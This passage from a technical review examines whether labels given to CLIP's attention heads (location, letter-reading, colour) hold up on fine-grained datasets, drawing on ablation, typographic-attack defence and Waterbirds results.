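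Better evidence for the labels comes from Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Removing only the location heads from ViT-B/16 reduced accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect, so the location label correctly predicted that this task would suffer. However, Country-211 tests location directly, whereas in species recognition location is only one of many possible clues.

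Two of the datasets are fine-grained: Food-101, with 101 dishes, and Oxford Pets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and training data | Food-101, unchanged | High removed | Low removed | Oxford Pets, unchanged | High removed | Low removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 84.0 | 73.4 | 82.1 | 50.1 | 46.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 41.7 | 38.1 | 40.8 | 26.5 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
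| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 88.7 | 76.4 | 87.4 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 86.6 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 65.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 93.1 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 91.0 | 86.5 | 90.4 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 57.2 |

On Food-101, removing the high-scoring heads lowers accuracy more than removing the other group in every model. On Oxford Pets, the choice of group makes little difference, and both ViT-L/14 models become slightly more accurate when either group is removed. The Oxford Pets results may be unreliable because the unchanged models score so poorly. The newer base-size models in the earlier comparison reach about 94% on this dataset, and a gap that large suggests a problem with the class sentences or the set-up. The results on these two datasets do not show that consistent heads generally matter more for fine-grained classes.

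*Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) reports a different kind of consistency on fine-grained data. It fine-tunes CLIP and counts the heads whose weights change in a direction that matches the text of a trained concept. The count was 74 of 96 heads for Flowers102, a dataset of flower categories, and 61 of 96 for FGVC-Aircraft. A control experiment on pictures of charts kept the images and settings but changed the texts. The number of matching heads fell from 41 to zero, although the model still learned its task. The counts therefore depend heavily on the texts used in training. They also describe what fine-tuning changed, not the role a head had before.

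Madasu and colleagues also found that removing high-scoring heads makes CLIP less socially biased. They matched pictures of people with neutral sentences, such as "A photo of" followed by one of 104 occupations, and measured how over-represented the most favoured group was among the best matches. On FairFace, a dataset of faces, this measure fell in 11 of 12 comparisons across six models. The largest drop was from 64.6 to 55.6, for race in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but many others were below one point. But on a second dataset, gender bias in the same model rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

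They conclude that the heads most important for accuracy are also the main carriers of bias. The published bias results do not include random or low-scoring heads, so they don't show that consistent heads carry more bias than others. But they do show that a head with a coherent list of texts can still make a harmful contribution.

### Labels and the main direction of a head

A head's output varies in many directions, and its label may describe only one of them. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, checked whether TextSpan mostly describes the first principal component, the direction in which the output varies most. For each of the 64 late heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, they chose five texts with TextSpan, and another five that best reproduce the first component alone. They then calculated

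Z = |s − μ| / σ

where s is the cosine similarity between the two sets of texts, μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool, and σ is the standard deviation. If s were 0.8, μ 0.5 and σ 0.1, for example, Z would be 3.

Agreement was strongest for the "letters" head, head 8 of layer 22, where Z is 4.93. TextSpan and the first component both gave only texts like "A photo with the letter F". For head 8 of layer 20, which Basile and colleagues call a "scenery" head, Z is 0.02. TextSpan gave texts such as "Image taken in Norway" and "A skirt", while the first component gave "Crisp autumn leaves" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". Across all 64 heads, Z is above 2 for 14 and below 1 for 29.

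The same two heads also differ in how much their lists changed in a second run of TextSpan. For the letters head, Basile and colleagues obtained the same five texts as Gandelsman and colleagues, in a slightly different order. For the scenery head, the two lists share only "Vibrant urban energy". Madasu and colleagues labeled this head "locations" and gave it a score of 3.

The test measures whether TextSpan's list resembles the first component, so a low Z does not make a label wrong. Head 11 of layer 22 has a list about colours and tones, but its Z is only 0.58. Basile and colleagues suggest that in such cases the role is spread over several components. A head can also have a high Z without a clear role, because the first component need not have a simple meaning. The "descriptive" head 5 of layer 21 reaches 2.94, more than the 2.73 of the geographical head in the same layer.

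The first component also explains only about 10% of a head's variance on average in the last four layers, and about 60 components are needed to explain 99%. Basile and colleagues then compare the components of heads across datasets, which tests more directly whether a head behaves the same way on new data.

### Heads that read letters

Letter reading is the best-supported role, because researchers have also found letter-reading heads without using TextSpan. They study the heads to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. For example, CLIP can classify a picture of a cat as a goose if "Goose" is written across it.

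Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell on them. Starting with the heads that attended to the words most, they removed each head whose removal improved accuracy on attacked pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one point. They removed between 8 and 29 heads, depending on the size of the model.

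Removing the heads improved accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a set of attacks with handwritten notes that was not used to choose the heads. It also made CLIP much worse at reading. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on a word-recognition test with a short list of possible answers, although it rose slightly on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is strong evidence for the assigned role, because the removal greatly reduced accuracy only where the task required reading.

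On two fine-grained datasets, FGVC-Aircraft and Food-101, accuracy changed by less than one point in four of the five models. In the fifth, ViT-L, it fell from 36.4% to 34.6% on aircraft and by 1.2 points on food. Some aircraft have their type painted on the fuselage, so a letter-reading head could help identify them, but Hufe and colleagues did not test whether this explains the drop on aircraft.

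The removed heads do not account for all of CLIP's reading of words in pictures. In every model, blurring the words worked better than removing heads, and with ViT-G it gave 79.6% accuracy on attacked pictures instead of 68.8%. The head in ViT-B that attended most to words is in layer 6, counting from 0, so labelling only the last four layers (8 to 11) would miss it.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined the output of such heads as well as where they attend. They split each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture, and compared the pictures that activate each feature. Features for objects tend to respond to pictures that look alike, while features for text respond to pictures that have little in common except similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor".

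Liu and colleagues used this difference to find letter-reading heads without class labels, then moved these heads' attention away from the picture. Averaged over five models, accuracy on one set of attacked pictures rose from 45.6% to 82.4%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. With the heads that *Dyslexify* selects, accuracy on the same attacked pictures was 63.7%.

Reading text is an unusually easy role to test, because a researcher can add a word to any photograph without changing anything else. It is much harder to change only the colour of a bird's legs, or to move the bird to another habitat without altering its posture or the light.

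### Neuron-head pairs

The labels are much less coherent in the versions of CLIP that use a ResNet, an older image network built from convolutions, which apply small filters across the picture. These models have attention heads only in their final layer. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, ran TextSpan on these heads and got lists such as "slr", "vantage" and "jetta" for one head and "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery" for another. They suggest that each head encodes several concepts because there are far fewer heads than concepts. The pool of candidate labels may also have contributed to the incoherence, since it contained the 30,000 most common English words instead of image descriptions like those used for vision transformers.

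Bu and Gandelsman therefore divided the heads further, into neuron-head pairs. Every neuron in the last convolutional layer sends its output through every head, and each pair is one of these paths. Head 21 alone gave the list beginning with "slr". When it is paired with neuron 624, the strongest text is "butterfly", and the pictures that activate the pair most show butterflies on clothing.

A pair is also simpler than a head or a neuron. Replacing every pair's contribution with its projection onto a single direction left ImageNet accuracy at 70.7%, the same as the unchanged model. Doing the same with whole neurons reduced accuracy to 66.9%. A single direction is much easier to describe with text than the 60 or so directions in which a transformer head's output varies.

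Even so, some pairs respond to unrelated things, and the texts can omit what makes a pair distinctive, which is the kind of detail fine-grained recognition depends on. For example, the direction of the butterfly pair is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", so readers could not infer the narrower concept from the text alone.

Bu and Gandelsman tested the pairs on Stanford Cars, a fine-grained dataset, but not on telling car models apart. They took the five pairs closest to "yellow" and the five closest to "convertible", and compared how strongly the pairs contributed with the true share of yellow cars or convertibles in each model year. The average correlations were 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". The pairs therefore respond to these properties in photographs of cars, but a yellow car could belong to many of the 196 classes.

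## Whether a head behaves the same way on fine-grained data

A head labeled using ImageNet pictures may behave differently when every picture shows a car or a bird. Basile and colleagues measured how much heads change across 14 image sets, one of which, Stanford Cars, is fine-grained.

### A similarity measure for heads

The measure compares a head's principal components on two datasets. Let u₁, u₂, … be the components on ImageNet and v₁, v₂, … those on the other dataset, all of length 1. Each component can also have a weight, w or w′, such as its singular value, which grows with the amount of variation along the component. The method pairs the two components with the largest dot product, then the best match among those that remain, and so on. A pair made of components i and j gets the score

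s_n = (u_i · v_j) w_i w′_j

and the similarity of the head on the two datasets is

sim = √( Σ_n s_n² / Σ_n (w_n w′_n)² )

The denominator multiplies the weights in order of rank, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The two datasets can differ in size and in the pictures they contain.

Suppose a head's output on ImageNet varies mainly with colour (weight 3) and slightly with pattern (weight 1). On car photographs, colour still has weight 3, but the direction with weight 1 is a new one at right angles to both colour and pattern. The colour pair scores 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 and the other pair scores 0, so the similarity is √(81/82) = 0.99.

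If the head keeps both directions but the cars differ more in pattern than in colour, the weights swap. Each pair then scores 1 × 3 × 1 = 3, and the similarity is √(18/82) = 0.47, although the head still provides the same two kinds of information. With weights like these, the score depends on what the pictures contain as well as on how the head works.

### ImageNet and thirteen other image sets

Basile and colleagues used 80,000 ImageNet pictures as the reference set. The other sets included small pictures of everyday objects, sketches, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers, and 10,000 images of random pixels. They ran the comparison on OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 and several other vision transformers.

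Averaged over all heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, Stanford Cars and the texture dataset DTD were among the sets most similar to ImageNet. The ranking of the datasets was nearly the same across models, with an average correlation of 0.97 between models. Basile and colleagues attribute the positions of Cars and DTD to their generic images. Only Cars is relevant here, because DTD's classes are textures rather than members of one category, so it is not fine-grained in the sense used here.

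The average is a poor guide to the labelled heads, however, because 320 of the model's 384 heads are outside the last four layers, and similarity falls with depth. Heads in the first layers, which extract simple patterns, had almost the same components on every dataset, but in the last layers, where the labelled heads are, only a few heads per dataset stood out as similar.

Some heads in the late layers changed across datasets in ways that fit their labels. Head 11 of layer 22, whose text descriptions are about colour, behaved very differently on ImageNet than on a set of greyscale sketches. Head 10 of layer 23, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled "counting", stood out on both handwritten digits and house numbers. Head 1 of layer 23 also stood out on both, but it did so on random pixels too, so its high score isn't evidence that it helps read numbers.

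A head in a late layer can score low even if its role has not changed. Basile and colleagues estimated how many dimensions each head's outputs occupy, once with principal components and once with a method that allows for curved shapes. The two estimates were similar in early layers and far apart in late ones, which indicates that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces. On a curved surface, the direction in which data vary most depends on where the data lie. For example, points near the top of a circle vary mostly from left to right, while points near its side vary mostly up and down. If car photographs occupy one small region of such a surface, the head's principal components can differ from those on ImageNet even though the head performs the same calculation.

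### What a high similarity can hide

The opposite error is more serious for fine-grained recognition. In the colour example, the similarity was 0.99 even though the smaller direction had been completely replaced. The smaller direction may be the only one that separates the classes, as in the two-species example for TextSpan.

Leaving out the weights solves this problem only for heads with few components. In the colour example, the similarity would fall to √(1/2) = 0.71. But it takes about 60 components to explain 99% of a late head's variance. If 59 of them stayed the same and one changed completely, the unweighted similarity would be √(59/60), which is again 0.99.

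The measure also does not identify what causes the variation, so it cannot distinguish a location head from one that responds to whether a bird swims or perches. Because principal component analysis first subtracts the average output, the measure does not capture any change that affects all pictures in a dataset equally.

High similarity on Cars is therefore evidence that a head's largest variations carry over. But testing whether the head still helps to tell one car from another requires the class names or labelled pictures.

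### Keeping only the best 5% of heads

Basile and colleagues addressed that question more directly by keeping 5% of a model's heads, setting everything else to zero, and measuring zero-shot accuracy. In ViT-L/14 this leaves 19 heads and no MLPs. They ranked the heads by three rules.

The simplest rule ranks heads by how closely their output resembles the model's output. For each picture, it computes the correlation between the head's output vector and the full image vector, then averages over all pictures. It uses no labels or class names.

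Another rule computes the same correlation after projecting both vectors onto the space spanned by the class texts. The projection removes variation that cannot affect the choice between classes. The rule applies the component score that Balasubramanian and colleagues developed for vision transformers in general.

The last rule uses labelled pictures. It classifies them with the output of one head at a time and ranks the heads by accuracy.

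The table shows the results in percent. It gives the range across the three rules for the best heads and the average over ten draws for random heads. BLIP is another model that matches images with text.

| Dataset and model | Best 5% of heads | Random 5% | All heads, no MLPs | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, OpenCLIP ViT-L | 92–93 | 39 | 89 | 93 |
| Cars, OpenCLIP ViT-B | 79–84 | 24 | 73 | 88 |
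| Cars, OpenAI ViT-L | 73–74 | 29 | 70 | 78 |
| Cars, OpenAI ViT-B | 56–58 | 15 | 51 | 65 |
| Cars, BLIP ViT-L | 67–71 | 27 | 66 | 72 |
| DTD, OpenCLIP ViT-L | 59 | 29 | 54 | 63 |
| DTD, OpenCLIP ViT-B | 51–52 | 25 | 51 | 57 |
| DTD, OpenAI ViT-L | 50–51 | 26 | 51 | 55 |
| DTD, OpenAI ViT-B | 41–42 | 16 | 41 | 45 |
| DTD, BLIP ViT-L | 52–54 | 27 | 50 | 55 |

With OpenCLIP's ViT-L, 19 heads are enough to tell 196 kinds of car apart about as well as the whole model. This is the most favourable case. In the three other CLIP models, even the best rule loses 4 to 7 points on Cars.

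On Cars, the selected heads also do better than all heads when the MLPs are missing. Adding the other 365 heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L lowers accuracy from at least 92% to 89%. These heads may add mostly noise on car photographs, or they may need the MLPs to offset part of their output.

As in Madasu and colleagues' experiment, depth may explain part of the large gap from random heads, because 19 heads drawn at random from the whole model would include only about three from the last four layers.

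The simplest rule never uses the names of the cars, yet it does nearly as well as the rule based on labelled pictures. A head may therefore rank high because it strongly influences the image vector in general, rather than because it represents something specific to cars.

None of the three rules uses the heads' labels, so a good result for the selected heads does not confirm that any of them is a "shape" or "colour" head on car photographs. Basile and colleagues examined what the selected heads represent only on two other datasets, one of traffic signs and one of handwritten digits. For the traffic signs, the texts that best described the selected heads' combined output included "An acute triangle" and "The number thirty", which fit the signs well. For the digits, two of the rules gave "Image with three people" as the best text. The number may be right, but the pictures contain no people,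 so a text's wording can be wrong on new data even when part of its meaning still applies.

### Turning whole heads up or down

Choosing heads one by one ignores how they work together, so Basile and colleagues also used labelled pictures to learn a separate weight for every head. This raised the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-L from 41% to 70% on house numbers and from 64% to 95% on satellite images.

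On Cars, the learned weights gave 93% accuracy, the same as the full model. In the other CLIP models, accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points, and only BLIP gained more, rising from 72% to 77%. If each head dealt with one property and only some properties mattered for cars, giving more weight to the heads for those properties should have helped more. One explanation is that the same heads mix useful and useless information about cars. But OpenCLIP's ViT-L was already highly accurate on Cars, which left little to gain, and the procedure leaves out the MLPs.

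The result does not hold for every vision transformer. DINOv2 was trained on images without text, so Basile and colleagues compared each picture with the average vector of each class instead of with class sentences. Learned head weights raised its accuracy on Cars from 43% to 72%.

### Reweighting the components inside a head

The method that gives *ResiDual* its name assigns a weight to each principal component instead of each head. For a head or MLP with output x, average output μ and a matrix Φ whose rows are its principal components, the new output is

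x′ = Φ⁻¹ diag(λ) Φ (x − μ)

Multiplying by Φ expresses the output in terms of the components, diag(λ) multiplies each one by its own learned weight, and Φ⁻¹ converts the result back. For example, suppose a head's output on a car is 3 along a background component and 0.2 along a component for headlight shape. Weights of 0.1 and 5 would change these values to 0.3 and 1.0, so headlight shape would count for more than the background.

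The components and averages come from ImageNet, the class texts stay fixed, and only the weights are learned from labelled pictures of the new dataset. Basile and colleagues compared this method with a linear map, a single learned matrix applied to the final image vector. In the table, "heads only" means the method left out the MLPs and kept only the components that explain 90% of each head's variance. All figures are accuracies in percent.

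| Dataset and model | Unchanged | Linear map | ResiDual | ResiDual, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, OpenCLIP ViT-L | 93 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Cars, OpenCLIP ViT-B | 88 | 92 | 91 | 89 |
| Cars, OpenAI ViT-L | 78 | 89 | 86 | 85 |
| Cars, OpenAI ViT-B | 65 | 83 | 75 | 70 |
| Cars, BLIP ViT-L | 72 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| DTD, OpenCLIP ViT-L | 63 | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| DTD, OpenCLIP ViT-B | 57 | 82 | 78 | 74 |
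| DTD, OpenAI ViT-L | 55 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| DTD, OpenAI ViT-B | 45 | 77 | 74 | 69 |
| DTD, BLIP ViT-L | 55 | 79 | 77 | 76 |

On Cars, ResiDual improves on the unchanged model in every row but never beats the linear map, which is ahead in four of the five models, by 8 points in OpenAI's ViT-B. The linear map has far more learned parameters, about 590,000 in the large CLIP models against 43,000 for ResiDual. It can also combine directions, whereas ResiDual can only stretch or shrink those computed from ImageNet. On house numbers ResiDual does better, reaching 86% with OpenCLIP's ViT-L against 75% for the linear map. The advantage of working inside the heads therefore depends on the task, and it does not appear on Cars, the only fine-grained dataset in the comparison.

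The experiment provides good evidence that the ImageNet components remain useful for cars. Basile and colleagues repeated it with components computed from each dataset's own pictures. For OpenCLIP's ViT-B on Cars, the full method reached 91% with either set of components, while the heads-only version reached 89% with the ImageNet components and 87% with the Cars ones. This comparison is more relevant than the similarity score because it measures accuracy on the 196 classes. But the method learns new weights for these classes, so the result shows that the information is available along the ImageNet components, not that the unchanged classifier uses it.

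The results also fit the worry about small directions. Dropping the MLPs and the last 10% of each head's variance did not lower accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes, in any of the five models. On Cars, it lowered accuracy by 5 points in OpenAI's ViT-B and by 1 to 2 points in three other models. The experiment removed the MLPs and the small directions together, so it does not separate their effects. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also so high, at 96% or more, that a small loss of information might not show.

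### Shared heads in a generative model

If heads keep their roles across datasets, similar tasks should depend on the same heads. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) tested this in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which passes an image encoder's output to a language model to answer questions in words. It studied the language model's heads, not the image encoder's, so the results do not apply directly to the labels given to CLIP's heads.

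They ranked the heads by how much of the variance in each head's output the class names could explain, using a method closely related to TextSpan. They then multiplied the top heads' outputs by −1, which also changes the input to later layers, and had the model classify pictures.

The overlap between two selections is the number of heads they share divided by the number of distinct heads across both. If two selections of 16 heads shared eight, the overlap would be 8/24, or one third. The heads selected for handwritten digits and house numbers overlapped substantially, as did those for two sets of satellite and aerial images. Inverting the heads selected for one dataset also reduced accuracy more on related datasets than on unrelated ones. Inverting the heads selected for digits even reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which show numbers.

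Part of this overlap may come from the selection method. The two digit datasets have the same ten class names, so the method looks for the same words in both. The inversion results are better evidence because they show that the shared heads affect the answers.

The controls in *Head Pursuit* are stricter than those for the 5% selection. Basile and colleagues compared the selected heads with random ones, matching the number taken from each layer. Inverting 32 selected heads reduced accuracy on house numbers to 17% of its original level, while inverting random heads left it practically unchanged.

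Texture recognition was less sensitive to inverting heads. On DTD, inverting 16 selected heads left accuracy at 94% of its original level, and inverting 32 reduced it to 58%. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads duplicate one another on this task. In another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, inverting only eight heads reduced DTD accuracy to 57% of its original level, so texture recognition does not always involve this redundancy. Neither model was tested on bird species, aircraft or cars.

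### Direct tests on fine-grained datasets

No published study seems to have removed CLIP's colour, shape or location heads one role at a time and measured accuracy on CUB, FGVC-Aircraft, Oxford Pets or Flowers102. The closest experiments either concern a different role or group the heads differently.

The best of these studies is Hufe and colleagues' work on letter-reading heads, because they chose the heads using general photographs, then removed them and tested the models on aircraft. On ordinary aircraft pictures, removing the heads changed little in most models. They also wrote the name of a wrong class on each picture. In the largest model, ViT-bigG, the wrong names reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 25.3%, and removing the heads brought it back up to 41.6%. Removing the heads raised accuracy on the aircraft pictures with wrong names in all five models, and on pictures of dishes with wrong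 names it raised accuracy by 20 to 29 points.

These heads therefore respond to misleading words on aircraft pictures much as they do on general photographs, and removing the heads has the expected effect on a fine-grained task. But a pasted word is the same kind of input on any picture, whereas a colour head would have to respond to colour differences in the aircraft or bird itself, which may be far smaller than those in ImageNet.

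The aircraft results also include a comparison with Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the class texts and leaves the heads unchanged. With ViT-L, Defense-Prefix reduced accuracy on ordinary aircraft pictures by 3.4 points, while removing the heads reduced it by 1.7 points. Both methods make the model less responsive to written words, so the losses are consistent with CLIP sometimes reading an aircraft's type from its fuselage. However, Defense-Prefix was trained on ImageNet classes, which could also explain why it does worse on aircraft.

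Madasu and colleagues tested Oxford Pets, but grouped the heads by their consistency scores rather than by a single role. Their other results show that the same heads remain important when the pictures change but the classes stay general. With OpenAI's ViT-B/16, removing the high-scoring heads reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 55.5% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and from 49.9% to 25.5% on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Accuracy on Oxford Pets dropped by only 3.6 points, but it started low, so this drop can't safely be compared with the others.

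A head can help on some data and harm on other data, even if the head itself does not change. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched every layer of CLIP for harmful heads, using 1,000 captioned photographs. They weakened the selected heads by cutting the attention weights on image patches to a tenth of their value and rescaling all weights to add up to one. The search measured only how well images and captions matched, not what the heads represent.

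With ViT-B, the share of queries that returned the right picture first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on other natural images, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on images of code, calculations and text for translation. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall partly to how much these images differ from the photographs used in the search, and partly to CLIP's inability to reason about such content. The second reason explains the low starting score but not the fall. Some heads that were harmful on ordinary photographs were apparently useful on these images. The same could happen on a fine-grained dataset, which they did not test.

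Work on DINOv2 hints at such differences. *Subtoken Vision Transformer for Fine-grained Recognition* (2026) describes a system that uses DINOv2's attention heads to choose which regions of a picture to divide more finely, such as a bird's wing edges, an aircraft's engines or a car's headlights. How often the system selects each head differs between datasets. This shows that different heads are useful for finding detail on different datasets, but it doesn't show what information those heads write into the residual stream.

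Liu and colleagues measure the length of the vector that a head adds to the class token, which could help to compare labelled heads on general and fine-grained pictures. They suppress a letter-reading head only when this length is unusually large compared with its length on pictures without text. On average, this reduced the loss in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 1.0 to 0.2 points for heads chosen by the similarity of the pictures that activate their features. The same measurement on a colour head would show whether bird photographs activate it as strongly as ImageNet pictures do. It needs no class labels, so it could not show whether the head's output helps to separate the species.

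## Removing background cues in a two-class bird test

Gandelsman and colleagues used their head labels to stop CLIP from classifying birds by their backgrounds. They removed the heads labelled as location heads and tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset designed to expose reliance on backgrounds.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds cut out of CUB photographs and pasted onto scenes from Places, a collection of photographs of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The 200 species are divided into two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, and the scenes show either water or land. This gives four groups, one for each combination of class and background.

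In the training pictures, the background usually matches the bird. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) uses two versions of the training set, in which 95% and 100% of the backgrounds match, and notes that trained classifiers usually do worst on waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of the 5,794 pictures have a background that doesn't match the bird, so a model gains nothing on average by relying on the background. Zero-shot CLIP uses none of the training pictures, so any reliance on the background comes from its original training.

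The birds come from a fine-grained dataset, but the task is coarse. CLIP only has to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", so random guessing would be right half the time.

### How removing a head changes the decision

With two classes, CLIP's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the invented example below, CLIP predicts "waterbird" if the waterbird score minus the landbird score is positive.

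| Picture | Other heads | Location head | Total | Total after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

Two of the four pictures show water, so the location head's contributions of +2 and −2 average to 0. Mean ablation replaces each contribution with this average, and CLIP then classifies all four pictures correctly instead of two.

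The ablation can also introduce errors. When the background matched the bird, the location head raised the difference in favor of the right answer from 1 to 3. Real pictures vary, so without the head CLIP may misclassify some that it used to get right with the help of the background.

### Results and the random-head control

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads they labelled "geolocation" or "image-location". As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

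| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Best of five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

All three unchanged models score below 50%, so in their worst group the background misleads them more often than not.

The control is the best of five random sets, which is harder to beat than their average. The location heads still beat it in every model, by 15.2 points in ViT-L/14 and by 5 to 6 points in the other two. The ViT-L/14 result is good evidence that the labels identified relevant heads. The smaller margins are weaker evidence, since a set chosen without using the labels would beat five random sets one time in six.

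The control also shows that a gain in worst-group accuracy can mean little by itself. In ViT-B/16, removing a lucky random set of heads raised it by 6.7 points, compared with 11.9 for removing the location heads. In ViT-L/14, the gains were 10.0 and 25.2 points. Some random sets may have worked because they happened to include location heads. If ten of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 deal with location, ten heads drawn at random from those 64 would include one or two of them on average. The paper does not list the removed heads or give the layers the random ones came from, so the two sets may also differ in size and depth.

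### Accuracy in each group

Worst-group accuracy can rise without any change in how much a model relies on the background. The unmodified ViT-L/14 correctly classifies 47.7% of landbirds on water and 66.2% of waterbirds on land. Any change that made it answer "landbird" more often would raise the lower figure and reduce the higher one.

The results for each group show that this is not the whole explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after removal. Its last row comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues, who also tested a CLIP ViT-B/16 but chose the components by score instead of by hand.

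| Model | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| ViT-B/16, Balasubramanian and colleagues | 92.0 → 81.4 | 50.7 → 74.6 | 53.4 → 74.4 | 94.8 → 85.7 |

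In every row, accuracy rises in both groups whose background contradicts the bird. A general shift toward one answer would raise accuracy in one group and lower it in the other, so the removed heads must have carried information about the background that influenced the decision.

ViT-L/14 does 47 points worse on landbirds over water than on landbirds over land. Removing the heads that carry background information reduces this gap to 22 points. In ViT-B/16, the gap only shrinks from 51 to 37 points. Because a gap remains in both models, other heads or the MLPs must also pass on information about the background.

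Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the ten components most strongly associated with location but not with birds. They also rebuilt the dataset without background scenes that already contained birds, because a gull behind a landbird makes the correct answer ambiguous. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, about twice the gain Gandelsman and colleagues found for the same size of model. But accuracy fell by 9 to 11 points in the two groups whose background matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy also rose in all five of the other vision transformers they tested. CLIP had the largest gain and the largest losses. Without a random control, it is unclear how much of the gain depends on which components they removed.

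Gandelsman and colleagues' overall accuracy figures for ViT-B/16 don't match their group results. They report that overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L/14 and from 77.0% to 84.1% in ViT-H/14, which fits the group results if about 22% of the test pictures show waterbirds. For ViT-B/16 they report a rise from 76.7% to 83.8%, but the group results with the same mix of pictures would give a rise from 71.7% to 77.0%. The improvement in that model is probably real but smaller than reported.

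### Why a rerun gave different figures

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal in *Debiasing CLIP* to compare it with their own method, Locate-Then-Correct, which uses the model's errors to find harmful heads. They used OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes. The table compares worst-group accuracy (%) in the two studies.

| Model | Gandelsman and colleagues | Gain | Yeo and colleagues | Gain |
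|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 11.9 | 49.7 → 62.3 | 12.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 25.2 | 44.5 → 61.8 | 17.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 6.1 | 50.3 → 58.7 | 8.4 |

The rerun confirms the direction of the effect in all three models. The size of the effect is less certain, especially in ViT-L/14, where the result after removal was 72.9% in the original study and 61.8% in the rerun.

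The choice of heads may explain part of that difference. With TextSpan, a person does the labelling, and Yeo and colleagues warn that people may disagree about which lists describe a background. Neither paper reports which heads were removed. The lists probably did not differ much, since both papers give the same five texts for head 2 of layer 22 in ViT-L/14, including "Urban park greenery". This also suggests that they used the same weights for this model.

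But the choice of heads cannot explain why the models' scores differ between the studies before any heads are removed. The largest difference is for ViT-H/14, which scores 37.2% in one study and 50.3% in the other. This 13-point gap is larger than the gain from removing the heads in either study.

The wording of the class sentences is a likely cause of the difference. Yeo and colleagues used "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Gandelsman and colleagues give "An image of a" as their general example but do not specify the sentences for Waterbirds. In Gandelsman and colleagues' results, the unchanged ViT-H/14 classified too many birds as landbirds, getting 84% of landbirds right on average but only 54% of waterbirds. Sentences that shifted its predictions towards "waterbird" would raise accuracy in its worst group but lower overall accuracy, because most of the pictures show landbirds.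 The rerun has this pattern, with a higher worst-group score and an overall accuracy of 69.5% instead of 77.0%. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing only the sentences.

A different data split is less likely, since the overall accuracies in the original study fit the class mix of the standard test set. The images could still differ if one group generated its own copy of the dataset, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did. The type of ablation probably matters little. Gandelsman and colleagues describe it as mean ablation in one place and as setting the contributions to zero in another. But Yeo and colleagues found no difference between the two in their method.

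Other versions of CLIP have very different worst-group scores before any cues are removed. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports 70.1% for one of OpenAI's models without removal, nearly as high as the best result in the table above. A worst-group score after removal therefore means little without the same model's score before removal, measured with the same sentences and pictures.

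### Removing sparse-autoencoder features

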